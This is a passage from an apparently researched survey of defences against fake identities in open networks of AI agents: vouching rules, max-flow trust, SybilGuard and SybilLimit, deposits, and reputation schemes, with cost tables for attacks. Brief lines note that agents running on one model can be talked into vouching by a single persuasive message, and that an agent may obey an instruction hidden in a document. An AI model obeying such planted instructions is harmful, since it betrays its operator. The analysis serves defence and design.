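| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Nearly 100 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 | Nearly 700 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | More than with two vouches, but a smaller gain |
| 2,000 | 2 | 5 | A slightly smaller share of the network, but more agents |

Based on the experiment, two vouches seem a reasonable default, and Debian also uses two. Part of the improvement over one vouch came from the extra founders, though, because the experiment changed both numbers at once.

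The paper reports a "precision" above 99% in every configuration, but this is the share of trusted agents that were still running, not the share that were honest. No experiment, including those in the appendices, had a dishonest voucher. The formal checks of PANDA's protocols cover team assembly and task completion, not trust. The results therefore show how far trust spreads among honest agents, but not how well the system keeps attackers out.

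### One dishonest voucher

Suppose a dishonest clinic persuades the hospital to sign for its agent. The clinic then generates 10,000 keys and signs a certificate for each. If the insurer's agent trusts every agent it can reach through a chain of certificates, however long, it will trust 10,000 false agents. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, calls this rule the simplest trust metric and the weakest, because a single bad link defeats it.

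Requiring two vouches helps less than it seems to. PANDA's agents needed two signatures to join the experiment, but the formula for trust requires only one chain of signatures, so an agent that applies the formula alone will accept a newcomer with one voucher. Even if every agent checked for two signatures, a pair of dishonest members could sign for any number of false agents, as Douceur's result on vouching implies.

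A depth limit stops only attackers at the outer edge. With n = 3, a clinic three signatures from the anchor can't add anyone, but a clinic two signatures away can add as many false agents as it likes. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) makes the same objection to depth limits in general. A smaller n leaves fewer positions to attack from but also shuts out more honest agents.

The network could instead let each member vouch for at most ten newcomers. Without a depth limit this only slows the attacker down. The clinic signs for ten false agents, each of those signs for ten more, and after four rounds there are 11,110. Combining the quota with a depth limit of three does cap the number:

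| Clinic's distance from the anchor | Depth limit only | Depth limit and quota of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 signature | Unlimited | 110 |
| 2 signatures | Unlimited | 10 |
| 3 signatures | 0 | 0 |

The same rules limit an honest network to 1,110 agents around each anchor. Enforcing them also requires someone to count the signatures. Each PANDA agent has only a partial map, so the clinic could sign for thousands of agents by showing different certificates to different members.

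### Maximum flow

Levien argues that no rule that judges each newcomer separately can resist attack well if extra signatures never count against anyone. Suppose the rule admits an honest agent that three others vouched for. An attacker who takes over those three can make them sign for a false agent in the same way. The pattern of signatures is the same, so the rule must also admit the false agent, and an unlimited number after it.

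Levien's remedy is to judge all agents together, so that accepting one can use up room that another would have taken. Advogato, a website that Levien built for free-software developers, worked this way from November 1999. Its method treats trust as a quantity that flows outwards from a trusted starting member, the seed:

1. Each member gets a capacity, which is smaller the further the member is from the seed.
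2. A member that receives any flow keeps one unit, which makes it an accepted member. It can pass on the rest of its capacity to those it has vouched for.
3. The software finds the maximum flow, which is the arrangement that accepts the most members.

In the following example, an attacker has fooled C into vouching for 1,000 false agents.

| Agent | Vouches for | Capacity | Can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
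| Seed | A, B, C | 10 | 9 |
| A | D, E | 3 | 2 |
| B | F, G | 3 | 2 |
| C | G and 1,000 false agents | 3 | 2 |
| D, E, F, G and each false agent | Anyone | 1 | 0 |

A reachability rule or a depth limit of two would accept all 1,008 agents. The maximum flow accepts the seed, A to G, and two of the false agents, for a total of ten. G gets its unit from B, which leaves both of C's units for the attacker. If B had not vouched for G, G would have had to compete with 1,000 false agents for C's two units.

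The false agents can sign for one another as much as they like, because any flow that reaches them has to come through C. In general, if the fooled members have capacities c₁, c₂ and so on, the number of false agents accepted is at most

(c₁ − 1) + (c₂ − 1) + …

On Advogato itself, the seed had a capacity of 800, members one or two steps away had 200, and members three steps away had 50. A fooled member next to the seed could therefore let in up to 199 false accounts, and a fooled member three steps away could let in up to 49. Levien reports that the site, with more than 1,000 active members, had very little spam or other abuse, and offers this as anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

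Ruderman found a weakness in the security proof. The formula uses members' capacities after the attack, and an attacker can raise them by bringing fooled members closer to the seed. In Ruderman's example, one fooled member has a capacity of 400 and 400 others have a capacity of 1 each, for a total of 800. The first member vouches for one of the attacker's agents, which vouches for the other 400 fooled members. They are now only two steps further from the seed than the first member, so each one's capacity rises to 25. The formula then allows 399 + 400 × 24 = 9,999 false agents.

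That figure is an upper limit, because the extra flow still has to reach the 400 fooled members, and the one with high capacity can pass on only 399 units. The rest would have to come through honest members who had already vouched for those 400. The attack breaks the guarantee, but an attacker may get in far fewer than 9,999 false agents.

In a comment on Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Matt Brubeck objected that an attacker might be able to get vouches only for its own agents, not for other members. He accepted Ruderman's reply that the attacker can put one of its own agents between the voucher and the other member, which at most quadruples the effort the attack takes.

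Advogato also needs someone to choose the seed, its trusted starting point. Ruderman explains that an attacker could copy the entire graph, with a false account for every real member and the same pattern of vouches. Without a seed, the signatures wouldn't show which graph was the original.

### SybilGuard

In Advogato, one server holds the whole graph and every member depends on the same seed. In *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), each member uses itself as the seed and communicates directly only with its neighbours. The links run both ways and represent strong trust between people, such as colleagues or relatives.

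A link between an honest member and an attacker's identity is called an attack edge. The attacker can create a million false identities and link them to one another freely, but must fool an honest member to get each attack edge. The false identities therefore form a large region with few links to honest members. A random walk, which follows a randomly chosen link at each step, will usually stay among honest members if it starts there and isn't too long.

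SybilGuard uses a variation on the random walk:

1. Each agent makes a fixed random pairing between the links by which a route can arrive and the links by which it leaves. A route that arrives by link 3 might always leave by link 7.
2. Each agent sends out routes of w steps, and the agents along the way record its public key.
3. The insurer's agent accepts the hospital's agent if enough of its own routes cross one of the hospital's, and the agents at the crossings confirm the hospital's key.

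Honest agents' routes usually cross, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. In a network of a million agents, two routes that each visited 2,000 agents at random would share four agents on average and have a 98% chance of sharing at least one.

Because the pairings are fixed, two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. All routes that enter the honest region by one attack edge therefore follow a single path and differ only in how many steps they have left. That number has at most w possible values, and SybilGuard accepts one key for each, so an attacker with g attack edges can get at most g × w false agents accepted.

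For n honest agents, the route length w has to grow in proportion to √n log n so that honest agents' routes still cross. In a simulated network of a million agents, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 false agents per attack edge. Above about 15,000 attack edges it gave no guarantee, because honest agents' routes were too likely to enter the attacker's region.

### SybilLimit

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaces the long routes with many short ones. Each agent sends out r routes of w steps, where w is now proportional to log n. Only the last link of each route counts. The insurer's agent accepts the hospital's agent if one of the insurer's routes ends on the same link as one of the hospital's, and the hospital's key is recorded at that link.

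A short calculation gives the number of false agents. In each of the r rounds, one attack edge lets the attacker place keys on at most w links in the honest region, for a total of r × w. If the honest region has m links, each of those keys matches one of the insurer's r final links with a probability of about r/m. The expected number of matches is therefore

rw × r/m = w × r²/m.

SybilLimit sets r close to √m, which is just large enough for honest agents to find one another. The result is then about w, which grows on the order of log n.

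Some of the insurer's routes will still cross an attack edge, and the attacker can choose where those routes end. SybilLimit therefore has the insurer count the agents it has admitted through each route, and reject a newcomer if admitting it would raise one route's count too far above the average.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False agents per attack edge | Order √n log n | Order log n |
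| The same, with a million honest agents | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges at which the guarantee ends | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for false agents to outnumber honest ones | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues prove that no method of this type can improve on SybilLimit by more than a factor of order log n. SybilLimit's guarantee covers most honest agents, but a small fraction, usually those close to attack edges, get weaker protection.

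### Do real networks have the right shape?

Both methods assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, meaning that after about log n steps, a random walk's position barely depends on where it started. Yu and colleagues tested three online networks with up to nearly a million members and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough.

Alvisi, Clement and colleagues doubt in *SoK* that this holds in general. SybilLimit first removes every member with fewer than five links, and repeats this until everyone left has at least five. Many networks mix too slowly without this step, but SybilLimit in effect treats everyone it removes as false. The removals shrank a network of Wikipedia editors from 92,117 members to 13,069, and a Facebook network from 63,392 to 40,757.

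Removing agents with too few links would eliminate PANDA's entire experimental network. The last agent to join has only two links, so it would be removed first. The agent before it would then have at most two and be removed next, and so on back to the five founders, who would be removed too because they have only four links each. SybilLimit could work on such a network only if members kept signing for one another long after joining.

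Honest members may also form separate groups. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods. All four worked in much the same way, ranking agents by how well they were connected to the trusted starting agent. In a test network with two groups of 256, each method ranked the starting agent's group first. An honest agent in a different group can therefore look just like a false one.

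Viswanath and colleagues measured this effect by calculating how often each method ranked a randomly chosen false agent below a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They rearranged the links in a network of 512 honest agents, without changing the number of links, until it split into two groups. As the split grew, the scores of all four methods fell close to 0.5. Across eight real networks, accuracy tended to be lower where the groups were stronger, with a correlation of −0.81.

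An attacker who knows the network can do better by choosing where to place the attack edges. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, Viswanath and colleagues kept the number of attack edges the same but moved them closer to the trusted starting point. The scores fell below 0.5, which means the methods tended to rank false accounts above honest ones.

The number of attack edges also affects accuracy. Alvisi and colleagues simulated an attacker that requests as many links as the honest network already has. On the reduced Facebook network, SybilLimit worked well when honest members accepted 1% of the requests, which created about 6,300 attack edges among 40,757 members, but its accuracy fell quickly at higher acceptance rates. Studies they cite suggest that people accept friend requests from false accounts much more readily than the designers had assumed.

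### Trusting only a neighbourhood

Viswanath and colleagues suggested using existing algorithms for finding groups in networks, and one of these did about as well as the specialised defences. Alvisi and colleagues then showed that an attacker could defeat that algorithm with two attack edges. If the attacker links its false agents in a particular chain, the algorithm adds all of them to the honest group.

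Alvisi and colleagues propose that each agent should accept only a limited list of others in its own neighbourhood. To draw up its list, the insurer's agent simulates a random walk that jumps back to the insurer with a fixed probability at every step. It ranks agents by how often the walk visits them, divided by how many links they have, and accepts those at the top. Alvisi and colleagues prove that if the insurer's group mixes well and has few links to the outside, then for most starting points in the group, nearly all the top-ranked agents are members of the group.

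Ruderman had proved a related limit for PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, which also relies on a random walk. If the walk stops with probability p at each page and cannot start at a false one, all the false pages together score at most (1/p − 1) times what the fooled pages scored before the attack. With p = 0.2, fooled pages that had 1% of the total score can give the attacker at most 4%, however many false pages there are.

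A neighbourhood list suits an insurer that mostly deals with hospitals near it in the network. It helps little when an honest stranger from a different group makes contact, and allowing such contact is a large part of an open network's purpose.

### What does a link between agents cost?

All these methods limit the number of false agents per attack edge or fooled member, so their protection depends on how hard it is to fool a member. In SybilGuard, two people who trust each other exchange a secret key, for example by phone. Each member also has a limited number of links, such as 30, so an attacker who takes over a well-connected member doesn't gain too many attack edges.

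People don't always vouch carefully. Someone opened a fake Advogato account under the name "rms", the initials used by the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, and Ruderman reports that 288 users certified it at the site's highest level. One of them was fairly sure that it wasn't Stallman but certified it anyway as a tribute. Advogato also used certifications to decide whose diaries to show each reader, which encouraged people to vouch for interesting writers instead of trustworthy developers.

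Links between agents could be much easier to obtain. PANDA requires a check outside the network, but the experiment left it out, and 1,000 agents collected 2,000 signatures in a minute. An operator who finds the checks tedious may let the agent decide whom to vouch for. An attacker can then send the same persuasive message to thousands of agents. If many of them run on the same model, a message that works on one may work on the others.

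Suppose an attacker can get a vouch by doing a small job well, at a cost of $5. The next table shows the cost of 10,000 false agents in a network of a million honest ones.

| Rule | Attack edges needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust anyone reachable | 1 | $5 | 1 cent |
| SybilGuard | 5 | $25 | 5 cents |
| SybilLimit | 1,000 | $5,000 | $10 |
| One false agent per attack edge | 10,000 | $50,000 | $100 |

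At $5 per link, the attack on SybilLimit costs $5,000, thousands of times more than the 70 cents it takes to solve five-second puzzles for 10,000 identities. If links cost a cent each, the attacker pays only $10. Viswanath and colleagues suggest using evidence of activity between members, because people often accept links from strangers but regularly exchange messages with only a few of their contacts. This evidence would be weaker among agents, since an attacker's software can keep up thousands of conversations at once.

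### Making vouchers share the blame

A network can make attack edges harder to get by punishing members who vouch for bad agents, through a loss of standing or money. ANP2 Network compares vouching under such a penalty to co-signing a loan. According to Ruderman, Google is believed to have lowered the ranking of websites that linked to known spam pages.

*HashDome Whitepaper* (Nanos, 2026) describes an untested design for military and infrastructure networks. A founding authority approves sponsors, who lock up bitcoin for a period. Sponsors may vouch for more newcomers if they lock up more bitcoin or lock it up for longer. If the authority finds that a sponsor has acted in bad faith, it removes the sponsor and everyone the sponsor admitted.

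Removing the whole group expels undetected false agents, but also honest ones. If a sponsor has admitted 500 honest agents, an attacker who tricks it into admitting one bad agent may get all 500 expelled. The design also depends on the founding authority to judge who acted in bad faith, so it doesn't avoid central control.

HashDome can't confiscate a sponsor's bitcoin, which weakens the deterrent against cheating. Nanos calculates that a sponsor will stay honest if cheating would earn less than the sponsor stands to lose, counting both the future benefits of being a sponsor and the cost of having the money locked up. For a sponsor with $1,000 locked up for a year at 5% interest and benefits of $100 a year, the lost benefits come to about $98 and the lockup cost to about $49. But an honest sponsor's money stays locked up for just as long, so only the $98 should deter cheating.

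A deposit that the network can confiscate would be a stronger deterrent, but honest vouchers would sometimes lose their deposits too. Suppose a false agent earns its operator G, and the network catches a fraction c of false agents. If the voucher is working with the attacker, the deposit has to be more than G/c to make the attack unprofitable. If honest vouchers lose their deposit on a fraction e of the newcomers they vouch for, because some newcomers deceive them or later misbehave, then each honest vouch costs at least eG/c on average.

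| A false agent earns | Deposit needed if the network catches 10% | Average cost of an honest vouch if 2% go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $2.50 | 5 cents |
| $5 | $50 | $1 |
| $50 | $500 | $10 |

If the network caught half of all false agents instead of a tenth, both the deposit and the honest voucher's cost would fall to a fifth. Each newcomer also needs a separate deposit. If the hospital's deposit covers only the clinic, and the clinic can admit 10,000 false agents without a deposit, each false agent is backed by only a fraction of a cent.

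Honest members have little reason to risk a penalty for a stranger. A newcomer that was safe when it joined may later obey an instruction hidden in a document, and its voucher would be penalised for something no check could have revealed. Members may respond by vouching only for partners they already know well. They also have a reason to keep quiet if an agent they introduced misbehaves.

The network could let vouchers charge newcomers a fee for risking a deposit on them. With a $50 deposit and a 2% chance of losing it, an honest voucher would need to charge at least $1 per newcomer. A voucher that knowingly admits false agents would need to charge at least $5, because it has a 10% chance of losing the deposit. But an attacker that can pass as an honest newcomer would pay only $1, so the deposit protects the network only if vouchers can tell attackers from honest newcomers.

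## Can trust scores earned from past work keep false agents powerless?

Puzzles, deposits and vouching control who joins, while a trust score is computed from what an agent does afterwards. If new agents have little influence until they have done real work, an attacker gains little by creating 10,000 of them. But false agents can supply the evidence that goes into the score.

### How a score is built

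The simplest score is the average of an agent's ratings. It has two faults: an agent with a single good job gets a perfect score, and a long record hides a recent change for the worse. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, use a formula that reduces both problems:

1. Each agent starts with one imaginary good result and one imaginary bad one.
2. After each job, the scorer multiplies both counts by 0.95, then adds 1 to the good count or the bad count.
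3. The score is the good count divided by the total.

A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5. One good job raises its score to 0.67, and ten raise it to 0.94.

Multiplying by 0.95 makes each result lose half its weight after about 14 jobs. If an agent with a long perfect record starts to cheat on every job, its score falls below 0.5 after 14 of them. Without this decay, an agent with 1,000 good jobs could do about 1,000 bad ones before its score fell that far. But an agent that cheats on one job in ten keeps a score of about 0.9. The formula gives a $5 job the same weight as a $5,000 job, so the agent can cheat only on the expensive ones.

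Scores also go out of date. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft for a proposed agent protocol, recommends accepting a score up to 24 hours old for a read-only request but no more than 30 seconds old for a payment. The draft lets competing providers, which Hood compares to credit bureaus, choose their own formulas for calculating scores, so a 0.7 from one provider may not mean the same as a 0.7 from another.

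### Praising rings and fresh identities

Suppose a clinic has 20 ratings, all zero. Its operator creates 180 false agents, and each gives the clinic a perfect rating of 1, which raises the average to 0.9. If each agent must solve a five-second puzzle to join, all 180 together cost just over a cent.

The clinic could also abandon its key and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Under Jia and colleagues' formula, one failed job lowers a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.33, so an agent that cheats on its first job gets a better score by starting again under a new key.

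Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, analyse whitewashing as a game. Many players repeatedly meet at random and can cooperate or cheat. They have limited lifetimes, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. A good deal of cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, can sustain significantly more cooperation.

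Newcomers have to start at a disadvantage because a cheater with a new name looks exactly like an honest newcomer. Suppose an agent can gain $50 by cheating once, and newcomers earn $2 less per job than established agents. The disadvantage has to last at least 25 jobs to stop the agent from profiting by cheating and starting again, and this costs every honest newcomer at least $50 too.

*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, covers the alternatives of charging for identifiers and using commitments to stop players from replacing theirs. A fee lets the network treat newcomers well but, like a deposit, shuts out agents that expect to earn little. Permanent identifiers again need a trusted authority.

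Hood's draft recommends giving new agents a score between 0.40 and 0.60. An agent whose score has fallen to 0.30 would gain by registering again, unless registration costs more than the better score is worth. Stokkink and colleagues argue that reputation must start from nothing, though they accept that real systems need exceptions, such as giving well-known identities some initial credit.

### EigenTrust

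One response to praising rings is to give more weight to ratings from trusted agents. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina developed this approach for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the agents it has dealt with, in proportion to how well they performed. Then, in repeated rounds, every agent passes its current score to those agents in the same proportions, and its new score is the total it receives.

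Suppose a hospital divides its trust equally between a laboratory and a pharmacy. The laboratory trusts only the hospital, and the pharmacy divides its trust equally between the other two. All three start with the same score.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 0.444 |
| Laboratory | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
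| Pharmacy | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.222 |

In round 1, for example, the hospital receives all of the laboratory's 0.333 and half of the pharmacy's, which makes 0.500.

Now an attacker adds two false agents that trust only each other. One of them does a good job for the pharmacy, which then divides its trust equally among the hospital, the laboratory and this false agent. Trust flows to the pair and never leaves. If all five agents start with equal trust, the pair holds 74% of the total after ten rounds and 99% after fifty.

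Kamvar and colleagues limit this by returning a fixed share of all trust in each round to agents that the network trusts in advance. If 20% returns to the hospital each round, the ring ends up with 22% of the trust, whether it has two members or two thousand. That is still more than the pharmacy's 16%. The network also depends on whoever chose the hospital as a trusted agent.

Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust works very well against three kinds of attack by malicious groups but poorly when two kinds of malicious agents cooperate. For example, some agents can earn trust by doing honest work and then pass that trust to others that cheat.

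### Why a score that is the same for everyone can't be Sybil-proof

In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that this weakness is general. No symmetric reputation function is immune to Sybil attacks, as *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) restates the result. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves it unchanged, so it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who gave them.

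The proof can use the copied network that Ruderman described for vouching, in which every agent has a false double. Because the two halves have the same structure, a symmetric formula gives the hospital's double the same score as the hospital. An attacker that began with the lowest score in the network now controls an agent that ties for the highest.

The insurer can avoid this by starting from itself, as SybilGuard's members do, and following ratings outwards. The doubles may have perfect ratings, but no path leads to them from the insurer, so they score zero. Each agent then has its own list of scores, so one insurer may trust the hospital while another doesn't know it.

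Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't cover scores of this kind, but they can still be vulnerable to false agents. Once a false agent does a good job for someone the insurer trusts, a path of trust connects the insurer to that agent, and the risk depends on how much trust can flow along it.

### MeritRank and TrustChain

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse aim for a "Sybil tolerant" system, in which false agents can gain only a limited amount. They conjecture that no reputation system can be fully general, free of trusted parties and resistant to Sybil attack all at once.

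MeritRank scores agents by how often random walks from a trusted starting point visit them, as do the neighbourhood lists that Alvisi and colleagues proposed. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) specifies a version with 10,000 walks, each of which continues with a probability of 0.85 at every step. A walk that enters a ring of agents praising one another therefore makes about 6.7 visits there on average before it stops, however many members the ring has.

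Iftode's draft adds trust scores to TrustChain, a system in which each agent keeps its own chain of signed records. Both parties to a job sign a record of it, and each record contains a hash of the signer's previous one. An agent that signs two different records for the same position in its chain leaves proof of fraud, and its score drops to zero. Otherwise the score is the product of three numbers:

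- **Connectivity** measures how much trust reaches the agent from a set of seed agents, by maximum flow or by MeritRank's walks.
- **Integrity** is the share of the agent's chain that comes before any gap or invalid signature.
- **Diversity** is the number of different partners divided by five, up to a maximum of 1.

A ring of false agents can sign thousands of flawless records with one another, but their scores are zero if no path leads to them from a seed. In a network without seeds, the score depends only on integrity, so a brand-new key gets a perfect 1. Iftode limits this seedless mode to closed networks.

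The draft's connectivity formula takes the trust that reaches an agent, which lies between 0 and 1, and divides it by 3, so no agent except a seed can score above 0.33. A network that required 0.5 would therefore reject every agent except the seeds. The graph also gives every recorded job the same weight, regardless of its quality or value, so a thousand one-cent jobs add a thousand times as much weight as one large contract. An attacker can therefore build up trust by persuading honest agents to sign for many trivial jobs.

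### Anduin

A payment is harder to fake than a rating if the money goes to someone else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments to rank service providers. Suppose the insurer's agent has paid a laboratory, and another buyer has paid both the laboratory and a clinic. Anduin treats those payments as a path from the insurer to the clinic, and the amounts paid limit how much trust can pass along it.

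An attacker that owns the clinic can create false buyers and have them pay the clinic, because the attacker gets the money back. To connect these buyers to the insurer, it must also pay the laboratory, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that if the attacker spends m dollars at providers the insurer already uses, its rating can't exceed m, however many false buyers share the spending.

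The researchers tested this on real payments through x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. The data covers 157 days up to 26 August 2026 and contains 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent. They computed ratings from 90 days of payments, then looked at the 813 buyers who, in the next 30 days, paid an established provider they hadn't used before.

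Ramji and colleagues inserted a false provider and any number of false buyers into the data, not the live market, and calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank on the buyers' lists.

| Ranking rule | First place with all 813 buyers | Top 25 with all 813 buyers | Buyers whose next provider the rule ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | $217,539 | $310 | 3.7% |
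| Spending by buyers with a provider in common | 2 cents | 2 cents | 12.1% |
| Number of buyers with a provider in common | $358 | $50 | 23.2% |
| Anduin, plain maximum flow | $4,673 | $898 | 4.8% |
| Anduin, amplified flow | $8,259 | $554 | 22.8% |

Plain maximum flow often gives several providers the same rating, because no rating can exceed what the buyer has spent. The amplified version raises that limit when more buyers have paid the same candidate. It predicts purchases about as well as the standard method of counting buyers with a provider in common, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent.

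The protection is weaker when an attacker targets a single buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but an attacker could reach first place on its list for $291. That is far more than the $1.86 needed under the standard method, but less than one fraudulent $1,000 claim.

The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already pays. If the insurer has spent $10 on a genuine service owned by the attacker, false buyers can pay that service and the attacker gets the money back. With fees of 1.7 cents a payment, the attacker could then use 100 false buyers to give another of its providers a rating of $1,000, at a total cost of $3.40. Plain maximum flow would still limit the rating to the insurer's total spending.

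Predicting a buyer's next purchase also doesn't show that the provider is good, because the data doesn't record whether buyers were satisfied. Only 3,656 of 136,646 buyers paid anyone again in the following 30 days. All the researchers worked at Circle, whose digital dollar, USDC, is the main currency on x402.

### AgentValve

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, limit how much honest agents can lose instead of ranking providers. They were responding partly to signs of coordinated false reviews on ERC-8004, an open registry for agents. Each trust link has a capacity in money, like a credit limit. Suppose the insurer wants to pay a laboratory $50:

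1. The insurer's software finds one or more chains of trust links to the laboratory that together have $50 of unused capacity.
2. A program on a blockchain checks the route, transfers the payment and reserves the capacity, so no other payment can use it.
3. If the insurer reports a good result, the program releases the capacity and adds $50 to the insurer's direct link to the laboratory. After a bad result, it destroys the reserved capacity. If the insurer reports nothing before a deadline, the program releases the capacity but adds none.

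Payments to false agents have to cross attack edges, the links between honest and false agents. If there are two such links with a capacity of $10 each, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment, however many false agents there are.

Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They labelled five parts of it as hostile, one at a time, and added up to 10,000 false agents to each. The amount at risk stayed at the limit. It grew 10,000-fold under two simple rules that set payment limits by the number or value of good reports. The test shows that the software does what the proof requires, but it compares the method only with rules that have no defence against false agents.

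They also simulated attackers who pose as buyers and destroy honest agents' capacity with false complaints. An attacker can destroy at most (H − 1) times what it has paid to honest agents, where H is the greatest number of links allowed in a path. With H = 8, attackers in the Ethereum network destroyed an average of 3.6 times what they had paid.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses. If a buyer fails to notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity comes back and the attacker can use it again. A patient attacker can also raise the limit by doing honest work first. After 20 such jobs for the insurer at $50 each, a provider has $1,000 of direct capacity and can take it all in one payment.

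Honest agents also lose business. Of 100 payments sampled on the Ethereum network, the most generous settings admitted 50. Most of the rest failed because the links couldn't carry the money by any route. In a larger and denser artificial network, the same settings admitted every sampled payment. A typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents to process, which is reasonable for an insurance claim but several times the median x402 payment.

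### OpenCLAW-Nexus

Jia and colleagues compared reputation with a puzzle as defences against false agents. In their system, many machines train a shared model and vote on whether to accept each update. They ran it on 1,000 machines in nine cloud regions and had an attacker add 300 false agents. The table shows how often the network made the right decision.

| How votes count | Right decisions |
|---|---|
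| By reputation | 84.2% |
| Equally, after a five-second puzzle | 62.8% |
| By a fixed initial stake | 47.6% |

The puzzle did little to stop false agents because 300 solutions cost about 2 cents. A rough calculation suggests why reputation helped. An update needs 67% of the votes to pass. If all 300 false agents vote against a good update and every vote counts equally, 87% of the honest agents have to support it. If votes are weighted by reputation, with honest agents scoring 0.85 and false ones 0.5, support from 79% of the honest agents is enough.

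The scores took about 50 rounds to separate reliable agents from unreliable ones. After that, reliable agents scored above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The second figure is puzzling because the unreliable agents failed 40% of the time, so the formula should put them near 0.6. Most of the results also come from single runs.

The false agents in this test were newcomers with no record. Jia and colleagues did not analyse attackers that first behave well to build a reputation, but they note that these would take longer to detect. Their method also needs a public set of test questions to judge each agent's work, so it suits image recognition better than opinions about a clinic.

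### Reputation for particular skills

An agent that is good at booking appointments may be bad at filing claims, so a single overall score can be misleading. Xia and Wang studied separate scores for each skill, using published results from 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Choosing the best agent for each app instead of the best overall raised the average result from 0.743 to 0.784.

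Separate scores leave little evidence for each skill, so a network may borrow some from related skills. With a borrowing rate of 0.1, ten appointment bookings count as much as one claim. But if an agent has never filed a claim, its score for claims depends only on borrowed evidence. After B perfect bookings, that score is

(0.1 × B × 1) / (0.1 × B) = 1.

The B cancels out, so a single perfect booking gives the agent a perfect score for claims.

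Xia and Wang simulated this on the AppWorld records without running any agents. Note-taking was the easy skill, and phone tasks were the target.

| Simulated attacker | Did it win the phone tasks? |
|---|---|
| One agent with perfect note-taking results and no phone results | Yes |
| An agent that drops a bad record and returns with note-taking results only | Yes |
| Up to six false agents that share the note-taking results | Yes |
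| An agent with perfect note-taking results and some real, poor phone results | No |

Where the attack worked, routing regret, which is the gap between the best agent's true ability and that of the agent chosen, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of note-taking results didn't help, since one was enough for the attack to work. Counting evidence from one skill towards another only when the two really go together didn't help either, because the two skills used in the attack do go together.

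The defence that worked was to lend no evidence from other skills to an agent that had never tried the target skill. An attacker can get round this by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking results to win. After two failures, it didn't win with up to 64 perfect results, the most Xia and Wang tried. By their formula, though, 128 would give it the same score as 64 did after one failure.

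A starting value like the one in Jia and colleagues' formula would also weaken the attack, though Xia and Wang did not test this. If each score started from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a single borrowed result would give a score of 0.52 instead of 1.

AppWorld uses a program to check results, so false agents can't gain trust by praising one another. Xia and Wang exclude work such as writing and translation, where scores have to rely on customers' opinions.

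### What honest newcomers pay

Each of these designs makes new agents powerless in a different way, and honest newcomers can't avoid the cost.

| Design | What a newcomer faces |
|---|---|
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | A score of 0.5, and no part in coordination or the most important votes for 100 rounds |
| TrustChain | A score of zero until trust reaches it from a seed, and a reduced score until it has five partners |
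| Anduin | No rating as a provider until a connected buyer pays it, and no ratings to consult as a buyer until it has paid someone |
| AgentValve | A non-refundable fee equal to the first capacity it receives as a provider |
| Skill scores with Xia and Wang's defence | No credit from related skills until it has tried the new one |

Except in AgentValve, a newcomer with no record may be unable to get the work it needs to build one. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved providers, which brings back a central authority. AgentValve takes the simpler approach of charging a fee. A provider that pays $50 can accept up to $50 of work at a time from buyers who don't know it, and this limit rises as they report good results. If the victim reports the fraud in time, an attacker that pays the same fee can steal no more than $50, so it breaks even at best.

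Trust scores earned from past work are hardest on agents that exist for one task, because they stop running before they can earn enough trust. They need to use their operator's record instead. TrustChain allows this but divides the operator's score by the number of agents that share it, so that copying an agent doesn't multiply its trust. An insurer that runs 1,000 copies on a busy day would give each one a thousandth of its score, which makes an honest operator with many agents look much like an attacker with many false ones.

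Low pay for newcomers may not be a burden to a patient attacker. If newcomers earn $3 a job and the work costs $1 to do, an attacker makes $50 in profit over the 25 jobs it takes to become established. If it then cheats, it loses the higher future earnings of an established agent, but it still profits if a single theft is worth more than those earnings. An attacker in a hurry can buy an agent that already has a good record.

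## What have measurements of open agent networks found?

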